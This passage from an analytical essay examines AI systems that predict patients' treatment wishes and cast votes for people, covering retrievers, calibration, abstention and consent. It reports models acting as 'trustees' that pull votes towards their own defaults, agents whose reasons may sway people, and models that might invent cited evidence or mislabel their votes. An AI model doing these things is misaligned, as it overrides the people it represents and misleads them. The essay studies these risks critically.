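Suppose Alice had never written anything relevant. The model would still produce an answer, based on general patterns from its original training. If the answer was in Alice's style, her family might easily mistake it for her wishes.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice belonged for years to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and often repeated this view. More recently, she told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she still professed it to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the view that appears most often, even if Alice no longer held it.

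Marchegiani proposes a *retriever* instead. It would divide Alice's messages into passages, then find those closest in meaning to a statement in favour of treatment and those closest to a statement against it. Alice's family and doctors would see her exact words, with dates and sources, and decide for themselves what she meant. This could invade Alice's privacy, since a search for her views on life support might also reveal an affair. The family might also be left with conflicting passages and no clear answer, but Marchegiani regards this as a strength because the evidence itself conflicts.

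### Evidence that only hints at an answer

The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is either explicit or missing. Suppose Maya never mentioned resuscitation, but wrote at different times that she hated depending on other people, that losing her memory frightened her more than dying, that her mother had spent too long in hospital, and that she had admired a patient who stopped treatment. None of these remarks answers the doctors' question, but together they suggest that she might refuse resuscitation.

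Weak clues can add up. Suppose half of the people in Maya's position would refuse resuscitation, and each of the four remarks is 1.5 times as common among those who would refuse as among those who would accept. One remark raises the chance of refusal from 50% to 60%. If the remarks were independent, all four would raise the odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a chance of about 84%. But the remarks probably overlap, because several may express the same fear of dependence, and treating them as independent would make the prediction overconfident. A predictor would need data from many people to learn how much the remarks overlap.

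Marchegiani could reply that Maya's family can read these remarks too. Marchegiani counts thoughts about risk and religious values as relevant evidence, so her argument is meant to cover such cases. But reading the remarks is easier than judging how much weight to give them, and the 68% figure suggests that people who know a patient well often misjudge what that patient would choose.

The retriever also relies on inference. In Marchegiani's illustration, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she may have wanted it. Neither is about life support, so sorting them this way depends on assumptions about what donors and religious people tend to want, which is the kind of reasoning Marchegiani criticises in the predictor.

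She could also object that the prediction would not rest on Maya's values alone, because the figure of 1.5 comes from other people. That is true, but a sister who reasons that someone who hates dependence would refuse a ventilator also relies on what she knows about people in general. It matters more whether the evidence would have been a reason for the patient. Marchegiani imagines a model that uses someone's habits of ordering Chinese takeaways and watching horror films to predict that they would refuse life support. Even if people with those habits did refuse more often, the patient wouldn't recognise either habit as a reason, whereas Maya would probably recognise her dislike of dependence as one.

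Indirect evidence can therefore avoid the dilemma if it concerns values that Maya would have acted on, and if the predictor combines it better than her family could. The second condition needs to be tested in a trial, and Marchegiani accepts in a note that how accurate a predictor is without direct evidence is an empirical question. She wants researchers to compare the predictor with both the retriever and surrogates, and thinks the predictor would probably have to do significantly better to justify the loss of transparency.

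The first condition is hard to check in a fine-tuned model, because training spreads the patient's words across the model's parameters. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could give reasons, for example by citing an email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in a certain state. But a language model can invent an email, or cite a real one that didn't influence its answer.

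Combining the two proposals would help. A retriever could select the relevant passages, a model could make a prediction from them, and the family could see both the passages and the prediction. A tester could then remove a passage to see whether the prediction changed. The model's prompt would need to contain only the selected passages, which addresses Marchegiani's doubt that years of messages would fit.

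### Sharadin's objections and the replies

Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, questions whether language models are suited to predicting patients' preferences. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and a model that is good at one kind of prediction may be useless at another. He points out that climate models also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable them to predict medical preferences.

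Earp and colleagues reply that language models can already infer people's preferences on other subjects, so they may well be able to infer medical ones if trained on the right data. They want to settle this by experiment. The comparison with climate models does seem too strong, since people often express their preferences in text. But the reply relies on the transfer assumption, and good predictions about politics or shopping don't show that a model can predict whether someone would want a ventilator.

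Sharadin's second technical objection is that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as politeness or punctuation, can change a model's answer. If the model predicts that Maya wants resuscitation under one wording and that she doesn't under another, it is unclear which prediction the doctors should accept. Fine-tuning can also change which prompts work well. Earp and colleagues agree that this is a serious problem, though they note that wording influences people too. They suggest combining the answers to several wordings and restricting hospitals to well-tested prompts. These measures could make the predictions more stable without making them more accurate.

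Sharadin also doubts that anyone could validate a prompting method for all the situations in which hospitals might use it. Earp and colleagues answer that no method of deciding for incapacitated patients can be fully validated. The patient may have left no record, can't confirm the answer and may die. Patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before their illness. Earp and colleagues argue that the best available test is to ask people who still have capacity about hypothetical scenarios, then compare how well surrogates and predictors predict their answers. Where possible, researchers should also study people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

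These tests don't quite match the proponents' aim. In response to another critic, Schwan, Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. If Maya had refused intravenous drugs only because she was terrified of needles, they would not want the predictor to rule the drugs out. But a test based on people's stated choices would mark the predictor wrong unless it predicted her refusal.

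Proponents offer the personalised predictor as a reply to Sharadin's earlier complaint that using other people's data fails to respect the patient, and for the sake of argument he accepts that the reply works. Another critic, Annoni, does not. He argues that respecting autonomy means following preferences that the patient expressed through an act of self-determination, such as writing an advance directive. According to Marchegiani, Earp and colleagues respond that their predictor draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, and so stays closer to the patient's real values. This answers the complaint about other people's data better than it answers Annoni, because someone who comments on a news story about life support has not made a decision about their own care by doing so.

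Sharadin thinks a further moral objection is more serious than the technical ones. A system optimised only for accuracy can become more accurate by making people easier to predict, much as a video platform might push its users towards more predictable tastes. Earp and colleagues don't list this objection in their reply. It doesn't apply to a patient who is already unconscious, or to a model trained once on old emails, which can't become more accurate by influencing anyone. But Earp and colleagues also welcome having the predictor draft advance directives for people who are still healthy to approve or edit. If a company then retrained the model on the drafts people accepted, the model could become more likely to suggest wishes that people are easily persuaded to adopt.

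### What people wanted from such an agent

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), Sim, Foong and colleagues held workshops in Singapore in which 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained a GPT-4o agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Participants told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing. In each, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. Their feedback became part of the next prompt.

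Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. It matched their original choices in only 56 cases (75%). Always picking the majority choice in each scenario would have matched 53, so the personal information added little that such a small study could detect. The nine reversals show how Sharadin's worry could arise in practice, since the agent's reasons may have helped these participants see what they really wanted or may simply have persuaded them.

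Participants imagined several roles for such an agent, and often moved between them. It could ask questions to help them work out their values, or simulate difficult situations to show them how their values led to particular decisions. Some wanted an agent with more authority, which could defend their earlier wishes if their family disagreed. Others wanted it to speak for them but leave the final approval to a human.

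Participants also wanted the scenarios to be more specific. One wanted to know what kind of stroke the patient had had, because being bedridden could mean different things. Others asked the agent to consider the effect on their family, the cost and whether they would still be lucid.

Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Comparing an agent with a well-informed relative is of little relevance to these people, because they might otherwise depend on a doctor or public guardian who had never met them. But doctors in Singapore don't have to follow an advance care plan or an appointed proxy when deciding about resuscitation, so even an agent appointed as a legal proxy could only argue the patient's case.

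Sim and colleagues favour an agent that acts as a personal advocate and learns a person's values over time. Such an agent would do much of its work before Maya's stroke, while she could still answer questions, and the more she told it, the less it would have to predict afterwards.

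## Should a representative answer, abstain or ask?

Suppose Maya is well, and her town will vote on the driverless ambulances in a month. Her representative could vote on her behalf, *abstain*, which means giving no answer, or *defer*, which means handing the question to her or to someone else entitled to decide. The best choice depends on how likely a predicted vote is to be right and on what she would lose under each option.

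### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the probability that the predicted vote matches the one Maya would cast. A wrong vote costs *L*, abstaining costs *a*, and asking costs *k*, which covers the interruption and the time she spends on the question. If a correct vote costs nothing and Maya always replies, the expected cost of answering for her is (1 − *p*)*L*. The representative should answer only if

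(1 − *p*)*L* < *a* and (1 − *p*)*L* < *k*

Suppose *L* = 10, *a* = 3 and *k* = 1. Then 10 × (1 − *p*) must be below 1, so *p* must exceed 0.9. If Maya is travelling and nobody can reach her, the representative can only answer or abstain, and the threshold falls to 0.7. (Doctors treating a patient who can't communicate don't have even that choice, because doing nothing about a ventilator is also a decision.)

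People often ignore messages. If Maya replies with probability *r*, asking is worthwhile only when *r* times the expected loss of the next-best option exceeds *k*, the loss from asking. At *p* = 0.8, the next-best option is to answer, with an expected loss of 2, so asking is worthwhile only if she is more than 50% likely to reply. With these losses, asking is not worthwhile at any *p* if her chance of replying is below one third.

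Maya might also think it worse to approve the scheme wrongly than to reject it wrongly, since the town could vote again next year but couldn't easily cancel a contract. If the harm from a wrong yes is 10 and the harm from a wrong no is 4, a representative that had to vote should choose yes only if the chance that she supports the scheme is above 10/14, or about 71%.

Whoever sets these numbers largely decides how often the representative speaks for Maya. A town that wanted to report a high turnout could set a very high penalty for abstaining. It would be better to let Maya choose the numbers. Only their ratios matter, so she could do this without algebra. If ten interruptions would bother her about as much as one wrong vote, then *L* is ten times *k*.

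### Confidence and calibration

In *selective prediction*, a system answers some questions and declines others. Researchers measure its coverage (the share of questions it answers) and its accuracy on those questions. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage, but it raises accuracy if the system tends to be more confident when it is right.

*I-CALM* (2026) applies a similar rule to questions that have correct answers. Under the scoring rule in its prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds 0.7.

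A model might not follow such a rule consistently. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models' abstentions depended on the probabilities they assigned to their answers and, separately, on the confidence they stated when asked to assess those answers. The stated confidence predicted correctness less well. It would therefore be safer for the town to get a probability from the model and have ordinary software apply Maya's threshold.

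That probability also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the predictions given a 90% probability turn out to be right. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 give a probability for every answer option on the General Social Survey questions. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the squared-distance measure used earlier for Maya's 70% chance of yes. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecast that gives everyone the sample's own distribution of answers, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

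| Record | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

Miscalibration is the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Resolution is higher when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. All three kinds of record produced well-calibrated probabilities, but the demographic facts added almost no information beyond the sample's distribution.

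A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be of little use to a representative. If 60% of residents support the ambulances, a model that gives every resident a 60% chance of support is calibrated, but it never reaches the 0.9 threshold, so the representative would have to ask everyone. Good resolution, meaning forecasts that separate likely supporters from likely opponents, lets the representative answer for some residents without asking them.

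Good calibration on average can also hide errors on particular subjects. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions about daily life and 100 about politics, and gets 90 of the first set and 70 of the second right. It looks well calibrated overall because 80% of its answers are right, but it is overconfident about politics, the subject the town wants to use it for.

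*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a digital twin that could leave questions to the person it represented. The researchers recruited 88 people who do paid online surveys. Each answered 25 demographic questions and three short surveys on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4o then predicted their answers to 43 more questions. If the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%, the system filled it in. Otherwise, the person answered the question. To check the filled-in answers, the researchers had participants answer those questions too, before seeing the predictions.

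The twin answered 51.1% of the questions and deferred the rest. Its average error was 0.97 points on the questions it answered and 1.22 on all questions, which implies about 1.5 on those it deferred. Its confidence therefore helped identify the harder questions.

But it was probably overconfident. If its confidence had been calibrated, at least three-quarters of the filled-in answers would have matched exactly. The remaining quarter would then have had to be off by nearly four points on average, on a scale where six is the maximum, to produce an average error of 0.97. More likely, many more answers were wrong by a point or two.

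Participants' reactions also show that the burden of being asked varies. Over half valued being spared some decisions, but one interviewee wanted to answer the fun studies personally and leave the dry workplace ones to the twin. If Maya enjoys thinking about a question, *k* could be negative, and the representative should ask her even if it is almost certain of her answer.

### Confidence on a new issue

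Checking calibration requires people's real answers, which nobody has when the representative must decide whether to vote on a new issue. Chan and colleagues built and tested their twins with questions from the same surveys, so their results don't show whether a twin's confidence would be reliable on an unfamiliar subject.

Suppose the model is 92% confident that Maya would vote no. The expected loss from answering seems to be 0.8, slightly less than the loss of 1 from asking. But if predictions made with that confidence about the ambulances are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from answering is actually 2, and no one could detect the mistake from the stated 92% alone.

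Testing a random sample of residents, as described earlier, could reveal that the model is overconfident. If the town asked 200 people whose votes the model had predicted with about 90% confidence, and only 140 of the predictions were right, the model's accuracy on such predictions would be 70%, give or take about 6 points. The representatives should then ask everyone else too. A sample like this is worth the trouble when thousands of votes are at stake, but not when a personal agent is replying to a dinner invitation. For small decisions, the agent could ask more often about any subject it has not dealt with before, until it has a record of right and wrong predictions there.

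If Maya has only a 70% chance of saying yes, even the best representative will always ask her when the threshold is 0.9. That seems right, since she hasn't settled the question herself.

### Abstaining can change the result

Applying the rule to each resident separately can distort the result of a vote. Suppose 100 residents are evenly divided between A and B. Their representatives correctly predict how 75 of them would vote but are unsure about the other 25, of whom 5 support A and 20 support B.

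| Treatment of the 25 unsure cases | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 45 | 30 |
| Guess A for all of them | 70 | 30 |
| Guess B for all of them | 45 | 55 |
| Count each as half a vote for either side | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Count each as 0.2 votes for A and 0.8 for B | 50 | 50 |
| Ask, and everyone replies | 50 | 50 |

The town is evenly divided, but A wins by 15 votes if the representatives abstain and by 40 if they guess A for all 25. Guessing B for all 25 is the best guess for each individual and would be right for 20 of them, but it also gives the wrong total.

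Abstention is harmless here only if the people whose representatives are unsure split between the sides in about the same proportion as everyone else. That is unlikely if models are less accurate for some groups and those groups tend to vote alike. If one side's supporters have views further from the model's default, their representatives may abstain more often.

The outcome also depends on the voting rule. Side A has 60% of the votes cast but only 45% of all residents, so the scheme passes if it needs a majority of votes cast and fails if it needs a majority of all residents. Under the second rule, an abstention has the same effect as a no.

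### Alternatives to guessing

Reporting a distribution gives the right total in the second-last row of the table. This requires probabilities that are calibrated for these 25 people. A representative with a threshold of 0.9 can be unsure of someone's vote while correctly thinking there is an 80% chance of B. Fulay and colleagues' proposal for shareholder voting likewise lets a fund either round each investor's probability to a yes or no or leave it unrounded.

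Rounding each prediction to a yes or no, instead of keeping the probability, can reverse the result. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 55% chance of supporting a proposal, while another owns 40% and has a 10% chance. Rounding gives 60% in favour, but keeping the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 37%. The fund could then cast 37% of its votes in favour or all of them against. An ordinary town ballot doesn't let Maya cast 0.2 of a vote for one side, so there a distribution can only be used to estimate public opinion.

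Showing people the reasoning and letting them veto the result is closer to real participation. Under the shareholder proposal, investors would get a notice of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct misunderstandings or update their preferences. But a veto protects only the people who use it. If a model predicts 70% of votes correctly and half of the people it gets wrong object, 85% of the final votes are right. If only 2% of them object, 70.6% are right. Approval of a prediction is also weak evidence that it was right, as the research on choice blindness showed.

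Maya could instead name someone to decide when her representative is unsure. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already offer investors a similar choice among ready-made voting policies, including some with environmental and social aims and some based on religious principles. Fulay and colleagues compare this to electing a politician, because an investor has to accept everything in the chosen policy. If Maya named the nurses' union for health questions and her sister for taxes, the ambulances would fall under both. Still, she would have chosen these delegates herself and could ask them to explain their votes.

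Leaving the seat empty shows the town that it doesn't know what Maya thinks. A council that sees 25 missing votes may try harder to reach those residents, whereas 25 confident guesses would hide the fact that their views are unknown. This is a good reason to abstain when the decision can wait, provided the council reports the empty seats and does not treat the remaining votes as the view of the whole town.

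### How much will people tell a representative?

Asking Maya more questions in advance would leave her representative unsure less often, but she may not think answering them is worth her time. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this as a game between two people, each with an AI representative. The representative's expected position is a weighted average of the person's true preference and the model's prior, as in the earlier formula for shrinkage. The more a person reveals, the more weight their preference gets. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person tries to minimise the squared distance between that decision and their own preference, plus a penalty for revealing information.

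Nobody in this game reveals everything, which follows fairly directly from the assumption that full disclosure is infinitely costly. The model also gives less obvious results about how much different people reveal.

This example uses the functions from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples and assumes that the other participant, Tom, agrees with the model's prior. If Maya's preference is within one unit of the prior, she reveals nothing, and her representative repeats the prior. At 1.5 units, she reveals about 43% of the information, and her representative ends up 0.85 units from her true view. At 3 units, she reveals about 81%, and the gap shrinks to 0.56. People who disagree moderately with the model can therefore be represented less accurately than people who disagree strongly, because they have less reason to correct it.

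How much Maya and Tom each reveal also depends on the other's preference. If they are on opposite sides of the prior, each reveals more to stop the decision from moving toward the other's preference. If they are on the same side, each can save effort by relying on the other. On average, decisions fit their preferences at least as well when they take part directly as when they use representatives, but representatives can still leave them better off overall if taking part directly takes enough time.

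The paper covers only two people, and the incentive to reveal information would be much weaker in a town. If the decision were the average of 1,000 representatives' positions and everyone else's matched the prior, the same functions imply that Maya would reveal nothing unless her position was more than about 22 units from the prior. Small shareholders face a similar problem because their stakes are usually too small to justify studying a long proposal. Some people would answer anyway out of interest or duty, which the model leaves out, but the town still shouldn't assume that residents who told their representatives little are content with the default.

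### What has Maya authorised?

The probability *p* measures how well a representative can predict Maya's vote, not whether she has permitted it to cast one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines this problem for AI agents using the law of agency, which governs people who act on others' behalf. Kolt relies mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law. Under its rules, an agent must act within its authority and reasonably infer what its *principal*, the person it acts for, wants done. It must sometimes ask for clarification, though asking too often would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

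Suppose Maya has told her representative to vote for her on health matters. The ambulance scheme is a health matter, but it also involves a tax and a contract with a technology firm. The representative might be 95% sure how she would vote and still be unsure whether she meant to include questions like this one. If she has told it to vote on everything, it may have the authority to cast a vote it is only 55% sure of. It should therefore check both its authority and its confidence, and doubt about either is a reason to ask.

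The *Restatement* also warns that an agent may interpret instructions from a perspective quite different from the principal's. A language model could interpret them from its default perspective. If Maya asks it to "support sensible improvements to the ambulance service", a model that leans towards technology may count driverless vehicles as sensible even if she would not. Kolt mentions a proposal to train agents to remain uncertain about what their principals want, which should make them more likely to ask.

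Human agents must also tell their principals facts that are material or that they know the principal would want to have. This suggests that Maya's representative should tell her which of its votes rest on something she said and which are extrapolations. Kolt points out that how to find out what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is still an open scientific question. The model may therefore mislabel its own votes, so it would be better to base the labels on the tests that remove or replace parts of her record.

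### Delegates and trustees

A representative with clear authority to vote may still have to choose between Maya's opinion and her interests. In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people they represent would vote, while a *trustee* uses their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in a speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, arguing that a representative owes people his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. If Maya opposes the ambulances because she wrongly believes nobody will ride with the patient, a delegate would vote no, and a trustee might vote yes.

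*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how this choice affects models' votes. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters, and four models then voted on their behalf. The votes covered contested policies, such as increasing immigration, and five policies where experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how a yes and a no would each affect the person's welfare, either over six five-year periods or in the short and long term, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total.

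The researchers also recorded each model's vote when it wasn't representing anyone. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that default. The trustee figures are for models that gave most weight to the long term, and the figures for groups are averages over the four models.

| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
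| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When acting as trustees, all four models moved towards their own defaults, which tended to be liberal. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%. Republicans' votes changed most, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 points to 24. A trustee model might therefore erase much of the disagreement that a vote is supposed to settle.

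Trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The researchers see this as a possible benefit, but their test can't distinguish better judgement from a stronger pull towards the model's default, because every model's default already matched the experts on all five policies. A more informative test would use policies where the experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

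The voters were invented, so the study also can't show whether the delegate votes were accurate or whether the trustee votes would have served anyone's interests. Its clearest finding is that the instruction makes a large difference. The same model, given the same biography, can produce a different vote when asked what is good for the person than when asked what the person would choose.

The trustee role also makes the rule for answering or asking harder to apply. A delegate's *p* is the chance of matching Maya's vote, which the town can check by asking her. A trustee's *p* would be the chance of being right about her long-term interests, and she might dispute any verdict on those. A delegate has nothing to follow, though, if Maya has no view yet on a new issue.

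The representative often doesn't need to choose between the roles. If it suspects that Maya is mistaken about the paramedics, it can tell her that two of them ride in every vehicle and then ask how she wants to vote. When it can't reach her, a trustee vote is easier to defend if she agreed to one beforehand, for instance by asking it to follow medical evidence on health questions even when it contradicts her first reaction.

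### Can a prediction replace consent?

A bank might predict with 99% accuracy that Maya will give the hospital $50 at Christmas, but it would have no right to take the money from her account. The donation is hers because she decides to make it and is free not to. One can say the same of her vote. An accurate prediction is evidence of what she would choose, but she hasn't chosen yet, and she may want to wait, hear her neighbours' arguments or refuse to take part.

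Revel and Pénigaud express a similar worry about entire populations. They open with a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, whose narrator suspects that if someone found the formula for all our wants, we might stop wanting altogether. They also cite Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. They argue that people need to recognise themselves in such representations before they can consent to the power exercised over them. They also say designers should state their choices openly so that people can assess them and, where appropriate, consent to them.

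The best reply is that many people never consent under the present arrangements either. When small investors in a mutual fund say nothing, the fund's managers usually vote for them, often knowing little about their views. Low participation also gives activist investors and advisory firms more influence. If a manager would otherwise vote for the investor, a predicted vote also lacks the investor's consent, but it at least takes some account of their views. Fulay and colleagues therefore think AI representatives could give these investors more influence than they have now.

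This reply is weaker for Maya's town. If she doesn't vote, nobody else casts her ballot, although the people who do vote gain influence. The town could also use predictions without counting them as votes. If the scheme passes but the predictions suggest that most residents who didn't vote oppose it, the council could delay signing the contract until it has contacted more of them.

Maya could also give general consent in advance. She might authorise votes on certain subjects, set a confidence threshold, require notice of each vote and keep the right to cancel the arrangement. This seems enough for routine decisions, just as a client doesn't need to approve every letter a lawyer sends. But few people may bother, as the low take-up of Vanguard's pilot suggests. If a fund enrolled everyone else automatically, it would again be acting for people who had never agreed.

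People who hand over their votes may also gradually lose the knowledge and habit they would need to take them back. Fulay and colleagues take this risk seriously, but suggest that a representative could also draw investors in by explaining unexpected votes and pointing out proposals that touch on their values. They want pilot programmes to test which happens. A pilot would need to run for several years and check whether investors can still explain the proposals their representatives vote on, because a representative's questions protect investors much less once they stop following the issues.
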